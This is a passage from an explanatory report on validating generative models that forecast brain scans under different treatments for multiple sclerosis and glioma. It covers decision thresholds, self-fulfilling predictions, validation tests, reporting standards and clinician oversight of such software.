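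All these figures describe factual predictions made using a one-year scan. To compare two drugs for a new patient, a neurologist would use the model's counterfactual predictions, whose error rate is unknown.

### When a 20 percent risk is low enough

Whether 20 percent is acceptable depends on what the patient gains by taking the risk. Let $H$ be the harm from a lesion that the stronger drug would have prevented, and $B$ the burden of the stronger drug on someone who didn't need it. Staying on the weaker drug costs $rH$ on average, while switching costs $(1-r)B$. Staying is the better choice only if

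$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a residual risk of 20 percent, the right-hand side is 4, so skipping the stronger drug is justified only if a missed lesion is less than four times as harmful as unnecessary treatment. The table shows the same ratio, with 491 patients avoiding a drug they didn't need and 122 missing one they did.

Without a forecast, the risk is 33 percent and the limit is 2. After a forecast of a lesion, the risk rises to 54 percent and the limit falls to about 0.9. The model can therefore change the decision only for patients who put the ratio between 0.9 and 4. A woman who considers a new lesion ten times as bad as an unneeded course of ocrelizumab should take ocrelizumab whichever scan the model produces.

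The rule assumes that the action works, which is reasonable here because ocrelizumab prevents nearly all new lesions. If a treatment prevented only half of the harm, the limit would roughly double, and the case for skipping the treatment would be stronger.

### Staying on the weaker drug

Neurologists disagree about how much harm a missed lesion does. Some start patients on a strong drug, while others start with a safer one and escalate if the disease stays active. Atta (2026), in *Early B-Cell Therapy Linked to Fewer MS Relapses, Similar Disability*, reports that newly diagnosed MS patients had fewer relapses on drugs that remove B cells, such as ocrelizumab, than on older oral drugs, but their disability scores changed by similar amounts over two years.

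Multiple Sclerosis News Today's *Early high-efficacy MS drugs cut relapse risk, not progression* (2026) covers 3,316 Danish patients followed for a median of 7.4 years. Eighty-two percent began with a weaker drug and 18 percent with a stronger one. Starting with a stronger drug reduced relapses but not the slow worsening that happens without relapses.

These findings support the woman's choice of interferon, because they suggest that a missed lesion may do her little harm in the first few years. But if Danish doctors started the patients with the worst outlook on strong drugs, confounding by indication may hide some of those drugs' benefit. Longbrake (2026), in *Early High-Efficacy Therapy in MS*, expects two randomised trials of treatment strategy to help clarify which patients need which approach. Until results from such trials are available, nobody can say with confidence whether her ratio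 of harms is 2 or 10.

The harm from a wrong forecast also depends on whether her follow-up MRI happens on time. If she has her usual MRI after a year, the scan will show the new lesion and she can switch to ocrelizumab, after a year of weaker protection. If her neurologist postpones that MRI because of the reassuring forecast, the lesions may go unnoticed for longer, because most cause no symptoms.

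### Lowering the radiation dose

A wrong forecast is harder to correct in radiotherapy. Suppose the Amsterdam 2D model simulates the glioblastoma patient's brain at 48 gray instead of 60. If the generated scan shows less loss of healthy tissue and no extra tumour, his doctor may be tempted to lower the dose.

The predicted tissue loss agrees with earlier studies, but Huisman and colleagues acknowledge that the tumour predictions can be wrong. Harm from too little radiation would appear in the tumour, so the model shows the benefits of a lower dose for him more reliably than the risks.

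The threshold rule can't help him either, because it requires a residual risk, which nobody can calculate without follow-up scans from patients treated at 48 gray. By the time a real scan reveals regrowth, his course of radiotherapy is over. Doctors sometimes irradiate a recurrent tumour again, but that is a different treatment from giving the full dose at the start.

### Scanning less often

Scanning patients at low predicted risk less often, as Huisman and colleagues suggest, would reduce costs and spare those patients some hospital visits, which is a benefit to someone with perhaps a year to live.

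Suppose his hospital normally scans every three months but extends this to six after a reassuring forecast. If the tumour starts to regrow at a random moment, the average wait for the next scan rises from six weeks to three months. At the growth settings in TumorFlow, the tumour's edge would advance about 8 millimetres in the extra six weeks. The danger is greatest when the regrowth causes no symptoms, because new symptoms might bring him in earlier.

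Longer intervals also hide the model's mistakes from the hospital. If the tumour begins to regrow at seven months, a three-monthly schedule finds it at month nine and a six-monthly schedule at month twelve. A hospital that evaluates the model by how many "low-risk" patients have progressed by month nine would count this man under the first schedule but not under the second. The low-risk group would seem to do better after the hospital adopted the model, even if every tumour grew as before.

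Patients with worrying forecasts would keep their frequent scans, so the hospital would soon discover which warnings were false. It would be slow to discover false reassurance, which does more harm to a patient whose tumour is growing.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a forecast wrongly shows no new lesions, real scans will eventually reveal the error if doctors order them. But a forecast of a poor outcome can help cause that outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The death then makes the prediction look correct in the hospital's records.

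Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical case in cancer care. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to reserve the therapy for those with the longest predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most from it.

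Invented figures show the effect on the model's apparent accuracy.

| Tumour type | Alive at six months when all patients have radiotherapy | Alive at six months when only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Twenty more patients die within six months under the new policy. The area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model was working better.

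Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under ordinary conditions, using a prediction model can harm patients without reducing its measured performance. If a treatment helps every type of patient and doctors reserve it for those with a good predicted outcome, the model's area under the curve stays the same or rises. If all patients received the treatment before the model was introduced, those who no longer receive it are worse off. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic per patient, but the result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was before it was used. A glioma model that showed a tumour growing despite treatment could have the same effect if doctors then withheld the treatment.

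In multiple sclerosis, a helpful model could appear to fail. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the first table would all have taken interferon, but everyone with a predicted lesion switches to ocrelizumab. At the 1.5 percent rate seen on that drug, only about six of those 387 patients would develop a lesion in a year, compared with 122 of the 613 who had no predicted lesion. Nearly every warning would look false, even though acting on the warnings had prevented lesions in about 200 people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the same logic to show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing.

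Developers who retrain a model on such records can make it worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which over-reliance on a model's predictions led to more false positives once the model trained on data it had influenced. A model without a treatment input would learn that patients whose scans look active rarely develop lesions. The McGill model would avoid the simplest version of this error because its inputs include the drug each patient took. But if every patient whose scan looks active now takes ocrelizumab, the new records contain no such patients on interferon, so the model can't learn from them how those patients would fare on it.

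### How scans kept stroke patients from treatment

Stroke medicine has already had a long period of misplaced pessimism based on real scans. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, some tissue, called the core, dies quickly. Removing the clot can still save tissue around the core for hours afterwards. Doctors estimate the size of the core from a scan, often with ASPECTS, a score that falls from 10 towards 0 as the visible damage spreads.

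For years, many doctors did not offer clot removal to patients with a large core (a large area of damage). Specialists thought reopening the artery would be futile and perhaps harmful, according to Jadhav, Silva and colleagues in *Endovascular Therapy for Extensive Infarction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026). The main early trials therefore concentrated on small cores. The 2018 American guideline called the benefit uncertain for scores below 6, according to Endovascular Today's *What We Know and What We Don't* (2019). Jadhav and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5,316 and 10,635 Americans a year were ineligible because of a large core.

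The caution had some basis, since in pooled data from early trials, symptomatic bleeding occurred in 19 percent of patients with scores of 0 to 4 who had the procedure and 5 percent of those who did not. But withholding the procedure also limited the evidence that could have corrected the practice. Patients with large cores usually did badly without clot removal, and each bad outcome fitted the belief that they were beyond help.

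Six randomised trials then tested the belief. *Endovascular thrombectomy for patients with large-core ischaemic stroke* (Sarraj, Thomalla and colleagues, 2026) combined the data on all 1,886 patients. After 90 days, 31.1 percent of those assigned to clot removal had died, compared with 37.3 percent of those assigned to medical treatment alone. Survivors in the clot-removal group also tended to be less disabled, and about 1 percent of patients in each group had symptomatic bleeding. The evidence remains limited for cores of 150 millilitres or more, especially when treatment starts after six hours.

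The doctors were largely right about the prognosis. Even with clot removal, the median patient in the combined data had a disability score of 4 out of 6, which means being unable to walk without help. But the doctors wrongly inferred from the poor prognosis that treatment would not improve it. A clinician could make the same mistake when a generated scan shows a large tumour after treatment, because the tumour might have been even larger without treatment.

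Errors in measuring the core played a smaller part. *Overestimation of ischemic core on baseline MRI in acute stroke* found that MRI overestimated the core by more than 10 millilitres in only 6 of 156 patients. In one of them, the estimated core was 273 millilitres, but the final volume of dead tissue was 104.7 millilitres. All six had their clots removed. If doctors had left the arteries blocked, much of the misjudged tissue would probably have died, and the estimates would have looked correct.

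Practice changed quickly after the trial results came out. *RAPID-LC*, by Mir, Al Matairi and colleagues, compared patients with large cores at a group of stroke centres in late 2021 and early 2024. The share who had clot removal rose from 42 to 60.5 percent, and among those with the lowest scores, 0 to 2, from 4.3 to 32.5 percent. Outcomes did not differ significantly between the two periods, but a before-and-after study of 345 patients is weaker evidence about benefit than the trials are. Endovascular Today's *New AHA/ASA Stroke Guideline and the Practical Impact for Neurointerventionalists* reports that the 2026 American guideline strongly recommends clot removal within six hours for otherwise eligible patients with scores of 3 to 10.

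### Showing the scan to the patient

Patients may be as easily reassured as their doctors, and their preferences influence treatment. DELIVER-MS, a trial that compares starting with a strong drug to starting with a weaker one and escalating, also enrolled people who declined to be randomly assigned a treatment. *Disease modifying treatment preferences and decision making* reports that 85 percent of them said one reason was that they preferred a particular drug. A generated scan could shape such a preference before the neurologist has explained the forecast's error rate.

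Huisman and colleagues argue that a plausible picture of the future brain would make the possibilities more concrete, reduce uncertainty and support shared decisions. It could help a woman with multiple sclerosis who feels well and may not see why she should accept infusions and a higher risk of infection. A map of likely lesions could show her the reason more clearly than an explanation of T2-weighted images. But Huisman and colleagues support the claimed benefit with a 1997 article on what shared decision-making means, which did not test predicted scans with patients.

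Reducing a patient's uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty that remains matches her actual risk. A woman who sees a forecast image of her brain with no new lesions may reasonably take it as her result, even though one in five patients with such a forecast develops a lesion. She might then skip injections or delay her next MRI, and either would make an error in the forecast more harmful.

A risk estimate can support the same conversation. NeurologyLive's *Using Machine Learning for Risk Prediction in Multiple Sclerosis Following DMT Discontinuation* (2025) describes a Cleveland Clinic tool that estimates the chance of renewed disease activity within two years for patients considering stopping their drug. Its developers tested it on separate data from a trial of stopping treatment. The average for those who stopped was 12.6 percent. Under the threshold rule, a patient at that risk should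 stop only if renewed activity would be less than about seven times as bad as continuing a drug she no longer needs. She can consider that trade-off and disagree with her doctor about it.

A neurologist who does show the woman a clean predicted scan could also tell her that one in five patients with a similar forecast had a new lesion in the second year. That figure comes from real follow-up scans, so it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own certainty. No such figure exists for the man considering a lower dose of radiation. His doctor can say only that the picture is one guess, and should ask whether he wants to see it at all.

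## How to validate a treatment simulator before clinical use

The one-in-five error rate for clean forecasts comes from a comparison with real follow-up scans, and it applies to patients who stay on their current drug. Using the model to choose a drug also assumes that the difference between the two generated scans is right, that the neurologist will respond to it sensibly, and that patients will be better off as a result. Each assumption needs a separate test, and the cheaper tests should come first because a model that fails them isn't worth a clinical trial.

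| Test | What researchers compare | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in new hospitals | Generated scans and copies of the last real scan, each with the real follow-up | The model can forecast the course under the treatment given |
| Treatment swap | Scans generated for one patient under different treatments | Known effects go in the right direction |
| Trial reproduction | The average generated contrast and a randomised trial's result | The average effect is right for such patients |
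| Calibration of benefit | Predicted and real benefit in groups of patients | The model can tell who gains more and who gains less |
| Reader study | Decisions based on generated and real scans | Doctors can use a generated scan as they would a real one |
| Silent running | Hidden forecasts and later scans | Accuracy holds up in routine care |
| Randomised trial of the tool | Patients treated with and without it | The tool helps patients |

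### Accuracy against the last real scan

The simplest forecast is a copy of the patient's latest scan, which is hard to beat because most of the brain barely changes between visits. Gu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Place, Prior (P3)*, call this kind of forecast competitive for repeated MRI. *Forecasting Brain Tracer Distribution from Pre-Contrast MRI* used it as a reference, along with a second simple forecast that adds the average change across patients at each voxel to the latest scan. For glioma, Wang and colleagues compared Brain-WM with six other image generators, and Belkacemi and colleagues compared 3D-GlioPREDICT with the earlier 2D model, but neither team reports a score for an unchanged copy of the baseline scan.

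The score should also measure change, not overall resemblance. *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction* (2026) describes a model that forecasts brain changes in ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Its predicted scans had a structural similarity of 0.979 to the real follow-ups, which looks nearly perfect. But the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.478, so the predictions accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in the real changes.

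In multiple sclerosis, copying the last scan amounts to forecasting no new lesions for anyone. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier white-matter example, 330 developed a lesion, so this forecast would be right for 670. The McGill model would be right for 699. It is more useful than that small gap suggests, because it identifies 208 of the 330 patients who developed a lesion, while the copied scan identifies none. But if a developer reported only "70 percent accuracy", readers would not know that copying the last scan achieves 67 percent.

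Favero and colleagues compared their model with baselines that used only the average for each drug. A stronger baseline would use the one-year scan, which the model also receives, and predict new lesions in the second year for patients who had them in the first. Durso-Finley and colleagues tested a version of their 2022 model that used only clinical data, such as age and disability. When it predicted which placebo patients would have fewer than three new lesions, its average precision was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the best version, which also used the scans. For the most effective drug, both versions did no better than guessing, because 99.6 percent of patients had fewer than three new lesions.

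A model can outperform these alternatives and still predict only the average patient's course. Gu and colleagues check for this by comparing the prediction made from a patient's own earlier scans with two others: the prediction made from another patient's scans, and the average of predictions made from many patients' scans. They tested part of a model that forecasts breast MRI during cancer treatment. The error was lower with the patient's own scans than with another patient's, but the advantage over the averaged prediction was uncertain because its 95 percent interval included zero. The woman with multiple sclerosis needs a model that passes this check, because she can already get the average result for interferon from the trials.

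### New hospitals, scanners and subgroups

Developers can overstate accuracy by letting scans from one patient into both the training and test data. Fan and colleagues cite a study of another kind of health forecast in which the error rose by about 60 percent once the researchers kept each patient's data in only one of the two sets. Wang and colleagues kept patients separate and also tested Brain-WM on 61 patients from two outside collections. One of these contains many scans from around the time of surgery, and the other consists mainly of patients under active monitoring. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well Brain-WM forecasts the effects of chemoradiotherapy in a new hospital.

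The model should be tested separately for scanner effects, because it can learn to recognise a machine or a hospital instead of a disease. Researchers could exclude one manufacturer's scans from training and test the model on them. They could also scan the same volunteers on two machines within a few days and check whether the forecasts agree. These tests are especially important for the McGill model, because all its ocrelizumab patients came from the two OPERA trials, which may have used different scanners from the other trials.

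Researchers should report accuracy and calibration separately for groups such as older patients, women and men, and people with very active disease. They should also test whether the model's uncertainty estimates rise when it has less data. Fan and colleagues describe a study in which hiding half of the time points sharply increased a model's error but lowered its uncertainty estimates.

### What two patients or sixty-one can show

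Small test groups can't rule out frequent failures. Suppose researchers define a serious failure in advance, such as a generated scan that misses a regrowing tumour, and find none among $n$ patients. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Patients tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
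|---|---|
| 2 (test group for both Amsterdam models) | 78% |
| 12 (a subgroup making up a fifth of 61) | 22% |
| 61 (Brain-WM's outside patients) | 4.8% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if none of the 61 patients had a serious prediction failure, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 4.8 percent. Wang and colleagues report average scores rather than the number of serious failures, so the actual limit is unknown.

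Huisman and colleagues had several follow-up scans for each of their two test patients, but repeated scans of the same brain can't replace scans of more patients. Belkacemi and colleagues tested on the same two patients. Their 3D model's average error in the volume of the right hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was 3.4 percent in one patient and 1.1 percent in the other. Because the error differed threefold between these two patients, we can't predict what it would be in a third.

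In multiple sclerosis, the test group is larger but can still include very few patients with new lesions. Favero and colleagues used 466 of their 574 ocrelizumab samples for training, leaving 108 to divide equally between validation and testing. At an activity rate of 1.5 percent, a test group of 54 would contain about one patient with a new lesion.

The published scores fit that estimate. With only one active patient, average precision is 1 divided by the number of patients the model scored at least as high as that patient, counting the patient themselves. The reported average precision of 0.083 is 1/12. The area under the curve of 0.868 also fits if 8 of the other 11 patients tied with the active patient, which is likely when the score is a count of lesions. If this is right, the model's best-looking result depends on how it ranked one patient.

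For interferon, the test group would contain about 55 patients, 19 of them with new lesions. The reported area under the curve is 0.705, and a standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.86. The model could therefore be a good guide for someone in the woman's position or only slightly better than chance.

### Changing only the treatment

Including more patients would make these estimates firmer, but they would still cover only the treatment each patient received. Researchers can test the treatment input by changing it and checking whether the forecast shows effects that doctors already know about. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, did this with models that forecast measurements over time, such as blood pressure. Before training any model, they listed 21 known effects, such as norepinephrine raising blood pressure.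 They then raised or lowered one input, left everything else unchanged, and calculated the proportion of forecasts that moved in the right direction, where 0.5 is the level expected by chance.

The most accurate design scored at or below chance on four of the five datasets. On data from anaesthesia and intensive care, scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the designs, so some models had learned drug effects backwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confounding by indication is the likely reason. Doctors give norepinephrine when blood pressure is low, so a model fitted to the records can learn to associate the drug with low pressure.

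Penalising responses in the wrong direction during training raised the score above 0.99 for the penalised effects without making the forecasts less accurate. But the scores for drug effects left out of the penalty all stayed below chance, except for dopamine's. A developer who trains known effects into a model therefore can't count them as passes, and has to keep some effects back for the test.

For the McGill model, the list could include fewer lesions on ocrelizumab than on interferon, and fewer on interferon than on placebo. It should also include a label swap that barely changes the generated maps, such as laquinimod for placebo, since 57.1 percent of training patients on laquinimod had new lesions in the second year, compared with 58.1 percent on placebo. For glioma, a higher dose should increase tissue loss but not move the cavity left by surgery.

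Researchers also need to measure how much two generated scans differ when the treatment stays the same. They can do this by generating the scan twice from different random noise. If changing the drug does not produce a larger difference than this, the model has not shown a treatment effect for that patient.

A model can pass a test of direction while getting the size of the effect wrong. For example, it would pass if it predicted one fewer lesion when the true reduction was ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not cover the size or safety of a response.

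Researchers can use simulated patients to check whether a model estimates the size of a treatment effect correctly, because they set the true effect themselves. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used a program that generates artificial medical records to simulate the same people with and without blood-pressure drugs. The drugs lowered systolic pressure by 20.48 points, and the model recovered this effect to within 0.07 to 2.07 points, even when each simulated patient appeared under only one treatment. The model used classifier-free guidance, which can exaggerate treatment differences, but the researchers chose the guidance strength by how well the model predicted outcomes, without looking at the true effect. Glioma developers could run a similar test with a tumour-growth equation that includes cell death from radiation. This would show whether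 their method can recover an effect from clean data, but data from real patients is much messier.

### Reproducing a randomised trial

A randomised trial supplies a real treatment effect to aim for. Researchers would take the pre-treatment scans of everyone in the trial and generate second-year lesion maps for each person on both drugs, perhaps 100 per drug. They would count the lesions in the maps, using the same rules and the same brain slices as for the real scans. The average contrast is

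$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\bar N_i(\text{ocrelizumab}) - \bar N_i(\text{interferon})\bigr]$$

where $\bar N_i$ is the average number of new lesions in patient $i$'s maps for that drug. The researchers would then compare $\hat\Delta$ with the difference between the real groups, and should decide beforehand how close the two have to be.

In Favero and colleagues' training data, patients on ocrelizumab averaged 0.07 new lesions in the second year and those on interferon averaged 1.59, a difference of 1.52. In the first year the difference was only 0.56, because the interferon patients averaged 0.63. A good simulator would reproduce both differences.

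Matching the averages isn't enough, because the lesions were concentrated in a minority of patients. Interferon patients averaged 1.59 new lesions in the second year, but only 33.7 percent had any, so those who did averaged nearly five. A model that gave every interferon patient one or two lesions could match that average and still be wrong about almost everyone. The researchers should also check whether the model matches the share of patients on each drug who had at least one new lesion.

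Reproducing a trial's result doesn't test a model that has already learned from that trial. A program could ignore the scans, look up the average result for each drug and reproduce the trial exactly. The OPERA trials can't serve as an independent check on the published McGill model, because its developers pooled both of them with the other training data. But OPERA I and OPERA II compared the same two drugs, so the team could retrain the model without any OPERA II patients and then try to reproduce that trial. They would have to use the version that needs only pre-treatment scans.

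*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) shows that testing a treatment simulator against clinical trials is practical. HealthFormer, the paper's model of measurements such as blood markers, reproduced the direction and approximate size of published trial effects for many classes of drug. It also tracked changes in individual patients in a trial excluded from its training data. Even so, its developers write that they "do not present it as a counterfactual or causal engine".

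Passing this test would support the simulator's estimate of the average difference between ocrelizumab and interferon in patients like those in the trial. It wouldn't support predictions for dimethyl fumarate or for patients the trial excluded. To test the Amsterdam 2D model in the same way, researchers would need follow-up MRI from a trial that randomly assigned glioma patients to different radiation doses. The Oslo data include no such scans.

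### Whether predicted benefits match real ones

A simulator can reproduce a trial's average result and still mislead most of the people who use it. To check whether it captures differences between patients, researchers can divide them into thirds by predicted benefit and compare the observed benefits, as Durso-Finley and colleagues did with their 2022 model. In that test, patients with larger predicted benefits did gain more. Good calibration also requires the predicted benefits to match the observed benefits in size.

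| Patients, sorted by predicted benefit | Predicted reduction in lesions | Real reduction in lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Middle third | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest third | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The model ranks the groups correctly, and its average predicted reduction of about 1.5 lesions matches the trial. But it exaggerates the differences between patients. Someone in the lowest third might turn down ocrelizumab because the model predicts it will prevent half a lesion, when it actually prevents more than one.

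This check needs many patients. If Favero and colleagues' test group were divided into thirds, each third would have about 18 interferon patients, and the share with new lesions would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. Durso-Finley and colleagues used cross-validation to test on more patients. They divided their 1,817 patients into parts and trained the model several times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every patient served as a test case once. A third of a treatment group then has about 150 patients, which reduces the uncertainty to about 8 points. The patients still come from the same trials, so cross-validation doesn't replace a test in new hospitals.

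Even perfect calibration shows only that predictions are accurate across groups of patients, not for each individual. Fan and colleagues cite an audit in which models gave matching estimates of the risk under each treatment but different estimates of how many patients would be harmed by switching treatments, and trial data can't show which of those estimates is right.

The woman's choice depends mainly on the interferon forecast, so a well-calibrated forecast for that one drug would give her most of what she needs.

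### Decisions from generated and real scans

High similarity scores between generated and real scans don't guarantee that doctors will interpret the generated scans correctly. Belkacemi and colleagues found that some of their generated scans scored high but looked less faithful, while others scored low but looked plausible. They call for reader studies of whether clinicians draw consistent conclusions from predicted and real follow-up scans. Huisman and colleagues propose the stricter standard that physicians should make the same decisions from both.

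In such a study, researchers would select patients who already have follow-up scans and generate matching scans from their pre-treatment data. Each doctor would see the real and generated versions of a case several weeks apart, in random order and with the same clinical notes. Each time, the doctor would decide whether to continue treatment, change it or scan again sooner.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If doctors continue treatment in 80 percent of cases whichever scan they see, they will agree 68 percent of the time by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

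$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 84 percent gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Doctors also contradict themselves when they read the same real scan twice. The study should measure how often they do, because their readings of generated and real scans can't reasonably be expected to agree more than two readings of the same real scan.

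Researchers should separately count dangerous disagreements, such as when a doctor continues treatment after seeing the generated scan but would have changed it after seeing the real one. Checking whether the images look realistic is not enough. Fan and colleagues describe a study in which four surgeons found AI-generated videos of operations visually convincing but saw critical errors in how the instruments worked and how the tissue responded.

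A pass would show that a generated scan can stand in for the real one under the treatment the patient received. But doctors would use the tool earlier, to compare treatments before choosing one. A second reader study should therefore give neurologists the choice the woman faces and randomly assign them to see no forecast, a percentage or a pair of generated scans. The forecasts should be wrong about as often as expected in practice.

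### Silent running

A hospital can test the software on new patients before doctors see any of its forecasts. The model generates a forecast for each patient, the hospital stores it with a date and keeps it hidden, and researchers later compare it with the follow-up scan. Because the forecast is recorded before the scan, nobody can adjust the model to match the result. The hidden forecasts also can't influence treatment, so they can't cause or prevent the outcomes they predict.

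Silent running also reveals practical failures that are absent from a tidy research dataset, such as missing images, a new scanner setting or a patient who has had an unusual operation. The hospital should record how often the software refuses to make a forecast and how often it should have refused.

To measure a residual risk of about 20 percent to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 clean forecasts with follow-up. At the rate estimated for the McGill model, that would require about 400 patients, each followed for two years. The developers would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, or start again with the new version. A silent period would be a sensible start to the prospective test that Wang and colleagues plan for Brain-WM.

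### A randomised trial of the tool

Only a trial that compares patients treated with and without the simulator can show that using it helps patients. If the trial randomises individual patients, a neurologist who has used the simulator for some of them may think differently about those treated without it. Randomising whole clinics avoids this problem but requires more patients.

The trial should measure disability, serious infections and quality of life, and for glioma, survival and cognitive function. If it counted only new lesions, a tool that steered every patient towards ocrelizumab would easily succeed, even if it could not predict anything. The trial should also include a group whose doctors receive the same forecast as a percentage instead of a generated scan. If those patients do equally well, there is little reason to show the scan.

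If 12 percent of patients normally get worse within two years and the tool reduces this to 9 percent, such a trial would need about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomised clinics instead of individual patients. The trial would be several times larger than any glioma dataset used so far, which is a good reason to eliminate weak models with the cheaper tests first.

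### Reporting and credibility standards

Published guidelines cover most of these steps. Fan and colleagues recommend TRIPOD+AI for reporting studies of prediction models. They also list CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers the final reports. FUTURE-AI is broader and includes fairness, traceability and human oversight.

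These documents mostly specify what researchers should disclose or examine, and none sets a standard that a generated brain scan must meet. A team could follow every item in TRIPOD+AI and still have tested its model on only two patients. Researchers also often leave out recommended details. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools, none of which met every CONSORT-AI item.

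Simulators also have to meet standards from engineering. The US National Academies identified three research needs for digital twins, computer models of individual patients that researchers update with new data. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended, validation checks its predictions against reality, and uncertainty quantification measures how far off those predictions may be. A treatment simulator could pass verification because it responds to its dose input as designed, yet fail validation because that response does not resemble a patient's.

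The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, which represents a group of virtual people with type 1 diabetes, in place of animal trials for early testing of automated insulin delivery systems. Fan and colleagues stress that this acceptance followed extensive validation against clinical data and covers only that narrow purpose. Patients still had to try the systems before anyone knew whether they worked. By the same standard, evidence that a brain-scan simulator can compare interferon with ocrelizumab would not justify using the simulator to lower a radiation dose.

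## Human oversight in the clinic and the rules that require it

A simulator that passed every test would still be wrong about some patients, and hospitals usually expect the doctor who signs off on the decision to catch such errors. This works when the doctor can compare the software's output with something real. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises ultrasound operators to treat every automatic measurement as preliminary and to confirm that the software measured the right anatomy. But a neurologist looking at a forecast of how a patient's brain will look next year has no real image to check it against.

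### Why a signature catches few errors

Requiring a neurologist to approve each forecast makes someone responsible for the decision, but it doesn't make the decision safer if the neurologist can't tell wrong forecasts from right ones. In the earlier figures for the McGill multiple sclerosis model, 613 of 1,000 patients had a clean forecast, and 122 of those developed a lesion anyway. If a neurologist reviewed all 613 forecasts and rejected one in ten without being able to tell which were wrong, they would reject, on average, 12 wrong forecasts and 49 right ones. Of the 552 patients with approved forecasts, 110 would develop a lesion, the same 20 percent as without the review.

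A neurologist can do better than the model by using information it lacks, such as how badly the patient recovered from her last relapse. But working conditions often discourage doctors from overruling software. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has learned that a diagnostic system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system assigns the wrong diagnosis a 76 percent probability, and she starts a treatment that is dangerous for this patient. They compare overruling such a system to overruling advice from a senior colleague on the phone, and conclude that even conscientious doctors will predictably act on wrong advice in many circumstances.

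European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and a human signature alone does not satisfy it. Under the official guidance that Holm and colleagues cite, the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A neurologist certainly has the authority, but their competence to judge the forecast is more doubtful when nothing in the clinic shows whether it is right.

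### Two safeguards with some experimental support

Neurologists can limit over-reliance by writing down the treatment they favour, their reason for it and their estimate of the patient's risk before they see the software's output. This makes them think about the case without the generated scan in mind and lets the hospital see how often the software changes decisions.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, cite research on "cognitive forcing functions", steps that slow down or challenge a decision. These can reduce automation bias but require more mental effort. However, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect against bad advice. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' experiment judged every X-ray unaided before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still made them less accurate. Because every participant gave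 a first opinion, the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without one.

Recording a plan takes a few minutes per patient. It could also lead neurologists to rely too little on the forecast, since they may be slower to change a plan they have written down, even when the forecast is right.

The software can also show several possible futures with their probabilities instead of a single scan. A neurologist who sees that 20 of 100 generated futures contain a new lesion can tell that a clean scan isn't certain. The best evidence for this is indirect. In the research that Fregosi reported, confidence scores helped only when they were well calibrated.

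Fregosi and colleagues are testing a related design, in which software presents two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and the doctor has to choose between them. Each participant judges ten cases, five with a single recommendation and five with competing ones. They were still collecting data when they described the study. In a separate account of the project, Fregosi predicts that single recommendations will produce more accurate diagnoses, but that competing ones will make doctors feel more responsible for their decisions.

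A treatment simulator could use this design by showing a clean future next to one with several lesions. But two pictures of equal size make the outcomes look equally likely, even if one is twenty times more likely than the other. The probabilities therefore need to be at least as prominent as the pictures.

3D-GlioPREDICT takes five seconds to generate each scan. Producing 100 possible future scans for one treatment would take more than eight minutes, so the clinic would have to run the software before the appointment.

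### Safeguards that rest on reasoning and professional advice

The case for the other safeguards comes mainly from how errors arise, and from professional advice, rather than from experiments on the safeguards themselves.

Labels are the cheapest safeguard. If the words "generated scan", the treatment and the predicted date are part of the image itself, they remain visible when someone prints or photographs it. Radiologists often can't tell a generated scan from a real one, so a missing label could easily go unnoticed. Hospitals should also store generated scans separately from real ones. Otherwise a radiologist could compare a patient's next MRI with a scan that never took place, or a researcher could train a new model on the old model's output. A label only identifies an image's source, so a neurologist who knows that a scan is generated may still believe what it predicts.

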